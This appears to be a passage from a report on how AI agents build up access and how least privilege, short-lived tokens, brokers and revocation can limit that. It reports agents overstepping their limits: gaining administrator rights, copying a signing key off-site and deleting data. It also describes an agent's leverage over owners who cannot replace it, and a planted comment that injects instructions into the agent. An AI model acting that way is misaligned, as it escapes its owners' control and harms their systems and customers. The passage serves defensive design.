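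The threat of losing resources also gives little leverage over an agent that steals them or has no further use for them. The agents at Hugging Face paid for none of the machines they used there. An agent that will stop running in ten minutes loses nothing if a court takes its money next month. The argument works best for long-lived agents with lawful businesses and plans for the future, which also have the most to gain from lasting influence.

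### Taking access and being given it

An agent that seizes access usually gives the victim reason to cancel the credentials, rebuild the machines and find out who was responsible, as Hugging Face did. When people hand access over, there is no victim to raise an alarm. The agent has permission, the work gets done, and each extension of its access looks reasonable. Saving time is reason enough for people to grant access without being manipulated, but Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

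Childs held his position partly because the city had made him an administrator and ended up with no other. According to Shaw Law Group's summary, he had taken control of much of the network against management's wishes, so the city wasn't simply careless. But he didn't have to break in, and his refusal gave him power only because the city had nobody to replace him.

Stix and colleagues leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their classification because it is so uncertain. Arbel and colleagues discuss it as an objection to their own proposal, since successful A-corps might come to control much of the economy. They reply that the profits of automation have to go somewhere and might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors. People would have the legal power to do these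 things, but whether they would use it depends on how much they would lose by doing so at that point.

The owner of an A-corp would face the same choice on a smaller scale. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked how the agents spent money could take all the assets and close the company. But if the company was doing well, the owner might prefer to let the agents use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary.

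The same could happen at the invoicing company from the earlier example. Suppose that after three years its agent runs all the billing and the employees who understood the system have left. The company can still cancel the agent's credentials in a minute. But if replacing the agent would cost $700,000, the company has a financial reason to tolerate anything the agent does that costs less than that. The agent would have this leverage even if it never refused a request, whereas Childs had to withhold passwords to get it.

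## What keeps an agent's access from growing beyond its task?

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent's owner gives it only the access its current task needs, which leaves it fewer credentials to accumulate. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check after somebody misuses a privilege.

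### Why the rule is harder to apply to an agent

Least privilege works best when somebody knows in advance what the job requires. The developer of a payroll program can list the files it reads, but an agent decides on its steps after it has started. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but an ordinary token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can open. A read-only token would fit this task, but the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code.

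The access a task requires also depends on how the agent chooses to do it. An agent publishing a website might log in to the server as an administrator or use an upload tool that can change only that site. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing plans before granting permissions. If no adequate plan works with the agent's existing access, the system can propose adding a specific permission, offer a more modest result or ask the user for clarification.

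A company could instead try to predict which permissions a task needs from its description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 tasks at an invented company with 15 kinds of permission. Restricting each agent to its department's permissions reduced total exposure, a measure that gives dangerous permissions more weight, by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each description and predicted the permissions needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

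But the model also withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks, and Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do so in fewer than 10%. The 84.4% includes permissions removed by mistake, so not all of it is an improvement. The results in *PRISM* (2026) are more encouraging. On three public benchmarks, agents with a reduced set of tools completed nearly as many tasks as agents with all of them.

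### Deploying a website with less access

Suppose a company asks an agent to put a new version of its website online. The code is in one repository, and a hosting provider runs the site. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent a developer's hosting login, which would also let it delete the company's other sites and create new users.

A better start is to give the agent its own identity. The company registers it with the host as a separate user acting for a named developer, which avoids the logging and revocation problems of a borrowed login. The OpenID Foundation calls this its most important recommendation. A separate identity doesn't reduce access by itself, though, because an agent with its own administrator account can do as much damage as one that borrows somebody else's.

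Narrow, short-lived tokens help keep an agent's access from growing beyond its task. When an agent starts deploying a website, for example, it asks an issuing service for access. The service checks the request and returns one token for reading the repository and another for uploading to the site, each valid for ten minutes. Neither token works anywhere else. If the upload takes longer than ten minutes, the agent has to apply again. Between deployments it has no access, which the OpenID Foundation calls "zero standing privilege".

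*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a working website built along these lines. A user assigns each agent a level of trust, and the agent gets a session key that expires five minutes, one hour or two hours after its first use. The issuing service gives out each key only once. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random number from the website and sends the result instead of the key.

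Even a short-lived token may have too broad a scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a user can describe a task exactly and still have to approve a general kind of operation, such as uploading files. It proposes treating the task itself as the permission. For example, a host would accept one upload of a specific version of a site, and the agent would have no permission left afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

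If a host accepts only a fixed API key, the company can put a broker between the agent and the host. The agent asks the broker to upload certain files to the site. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the host's answer without the key. The agent never sees the key, so it can't copy it into a file or give it to another agent. It can still use the key indirectly for anything the broker allows, and if the broker's rules are loose, the broker becomes another confused deputy.

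The company can also bind the agent's token to a security chip, much as Chrome binds session cookies. The host then accepts the token only with a fresh signature from the chip, so a copied token won't work on another machine. However, another program on the original machine may be able to get a signature from the chip.

The agent might also hand part of the job, such as resizing the photographs, to a helper. The helper needs the image folder for a few minutes but doesn't need to publish anything. The issuing service can enforce these limits by exchanging the agent's token for a weaker one, which can't allow any action the original doesn't allow or last longer than the original. The OpenID Foundation recommends reducing access this way at every handover, so that a long chain of helpers ends with less access than it started with.

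The company needs a way to cancel an agent's access quickly. The host can check with the issuing service each time the agent presents a token, or the service can notify the host when it cancels one. Otherwise, the host will accept a canceled token until it expires. The company also has to cancel any refresh token, or the agent can use it to get a new access token.

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that revoking access while somebody is using it is difficult, because waiting for the user to finish may be unacceptable but stopping immediately may cause serious disruption. Interrupting an upload, for example, could leave the website half-uploaded. The host can avoid this by storing the new version separately and switching visitors to it only when the upload is complete.

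### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines most of these measures in one design. It adapts passkeys, the login keys that people keep on a phone or laptop and unlock with a fingerprint or PIN. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey because a person has to approve every login.

The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and controls the agent's keys. For the website, it would use the computer's security chip to create a key that works only with the hosting company. It would then show the developer a draft "mandate", a plain-language statement of what the agent may do. The mandate might allow uploads to one site for a week, require approval for any change to the site's domain, and forbid the agent to delegate. The developer would sign it with a passkey, and the host would store it with the agent's public key.

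Before the agent uploads files, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a description of the action. The software that runs the agent fills in the host's address from the live connection, so the model can't direct the signature to a different service. The host checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the key. Each signature also carries a number that must be higher than the previous one. If it isn't, the host revokes the key, because somebody may have cloned it.

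If the agent asks to change the domain, the developer's phone shows that exact change. Approval covers only that change, and nobody can reuse it. This is an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, in which an action requires two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. The authenticator also keeps signed records of every request it allows or refuses, and links them so that later tampering would show.

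Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design, so there are no test results. Ganesan found the recurring failures described earlier in five incidents, and estimates from reports of those incidents that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two.

Ganesan also states several limits. Someone with administrator rights on the machine could defeat the software check that identifies which program is requesting a signature. This gap is serious if an agent might gain those rights, as the agents in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems did. People may also approve requests without reading them carefully. Finally, the design depends on hosts accepting mandates, although a broker could handle hosts that don't.

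### What these measures do to the growth model

Short lifetimes and prompt revocation reduce the share of exposed credentials that still work. In the growth model, cutting that share from 80% to 20% lowers the factor from 1.2 to 0.3 and the expected total to about 1.4.

Brokers and narrow scopes mainly reduce the number of credentials exposed. If each credential exposes 2 others instead of 5, and 80% still work, the factor is 0.48 and the expected total is about 1.9. Doing both lowers the factor to 0.12 and the expected total to about 1.1.

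A simple assumption shows how short credential lifetimes would have to be. Suppose an agent finds credentials that people left behind at a steady rate over the past 100 days. If each credential lasts 80 days, 80% still work. With a 20-day lifetime the share is 20%, and with a one-hour lifetime it is about 0.04%. The four-month tokens that the OpenID Foundation's members have seen would all still work, for a factor of 1.5.

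This slightly overstates the benefit of short lifetimes. A service in constant use always has a valid token somewhere, and an agent might find the credential that renews it. An agent can also do a lot of damage in an hour, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

### What remains possible

An agent can do harm without exceeding its scope. The website agent has permission to change the site, so it could publish the wrong prices or replace the home page with a blank one. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that having a user's credential doesn't show that the user authorised a particular action. Shkolnikov proposes separate limits on time, spending and risk, with explicit approval for the most consequential actions, but hasn't tested them. A host can also reduce the damage by making changes reversible, as Railway did after the deletion at PocketOS.

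Some permissions are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. Suppose the website agent also reads visitors' comments and the customer database. An attacker could then post a comment instructing the agent to publish customers' details. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a rule that no agent may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something.

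Under this proposal, an agent uses units from an allowance to get extra access, and the allowance refills over time. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9. The system multiplies this number by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent would then have. For a combination of three elements, the multiplier is 1.5 for the first and 3 for the second, and the system refuses the third. Giving up access to the database doesn't reset the count of elements, because the agent may remember what it read. The count restarts only in a new session, after the system has discarded the agent's memory of the old one. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in practice.

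Noyan's test suggests that banning combinations of permissions can block legitimate work. When the model that predicted permissions was working, the bans added no measurable protection. Without it, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer-grained permissions and should apply while the agent is working, when the system can detect which permissions the agent uses together.

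The holder of a signing key can get around revocation by replacing any token the owner cancels. OpenAI found that agents had copied its package store's signing key to an outside site, so deleting the copies in its own systems would not have been enough. In such a case the owner has to replace the key, which also cancels every legitimate token signed with it. OpenAI still regards least privilege as vital, but warns in its report against relying completely on any single control.

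People also undo these measures for convenience. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents that includes a mode called "YOLO", in which a language model works out what permissions an agent lacks and grants them automatically. The safest settings require the user to create each permission, which is work that many people want an agent to save them.

The OpenID Foundation recommends setting rules in advance, because people stop reading approval requests when an agent sends hundreds of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that participants set before a simulated day with approving each action and with automated review. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Rules that require the agent to ask also bring back the prompts they were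 meant to replace.

### Training a model to ask first

Most of these measures cover only the access that a company knows about. If the website agent finds an administrator's old token in a forgotten file, the token may work however narrow the agent's own permissions are. A model that asked before using unfamiliar credentials could prevent the misuse even though the company had overlooked the token.

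OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company withdrew from internal use after it took unwanted actions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to act without permission less often, built tests from the incidents and added monitoring. The company reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Because OpenAI made several changes together, this is only modest evidence that the training itself helped.

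The clearest measurements are of a related habit, choosing the least powerful tool that will do the job. Yang and colleagues trained small models on examples of this, then rewarded them for trying limited tools before broader ones. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of unnecessary privilege fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss of general ability. Instructing models to use less privilege also helped, but less so after a tool had failed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* found that instructions worked better alongside labels showing how much power each tool had. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a broader tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

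General safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using more access than their task needs. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's use of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

None of the models in these tool tests had to decide whether to use a credential it had found by accident. In the earlier experiment with blocked official routes, an approved way to report the problem prevented most of the shortcuts, so an agent that has somebody to ask can ask for access instead of taking it. Training agents to ask could backfire if they asked so often that people approved every request.

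The choice of reward also matters. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) penalises excess authority that a program can measure directly, rather than having another model judge the agent's behaviour. This should make it harder for the agent to earn a reward just by sounding cautious.

### Standards and adoption

Standards already exist for many of the technical parts. A 2020 standard covers exchanging one token for another, and a 2023 standard covers tying a token to a key. The OpenID Foundation finished its specifications for sharing revocation notices in 2025. The parts specific to agents are less mature. In March 2026, extensions to add key-bound tokens and separate program identities to the Model Context Protocol were still drafts.

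NIST's project on agent identity has added a summary of public comments to its draft paper, which Ganesan cites, but the paper is still some way from a standard that companies could follow. In response to a separate NIST inquiry, the OpenID Foundation asked for explicit limits on how long agents' tokens last. It also wanted NIST to recommend that AI companies accept safer logins than API keys.

There is no agreed rule for what an agent should be able to access when it works for a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions. It could have only the permissions all twelve share, or every permission that any of them has. It is also unsettled whether an agent should keep its identity after an update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity. That would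 make the identity question less urgent for access, though investigators would still need to know which version had acted.

Adoption is low where anyone has measured it. In the survey mentioned earlier, 88% of the open-source tool programs needed credentials, but few used OAuth. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a security company's finding that accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more access than they needed. These last two figures mostly describe ordinary software, whose needs are much easier to predict than an agent's.
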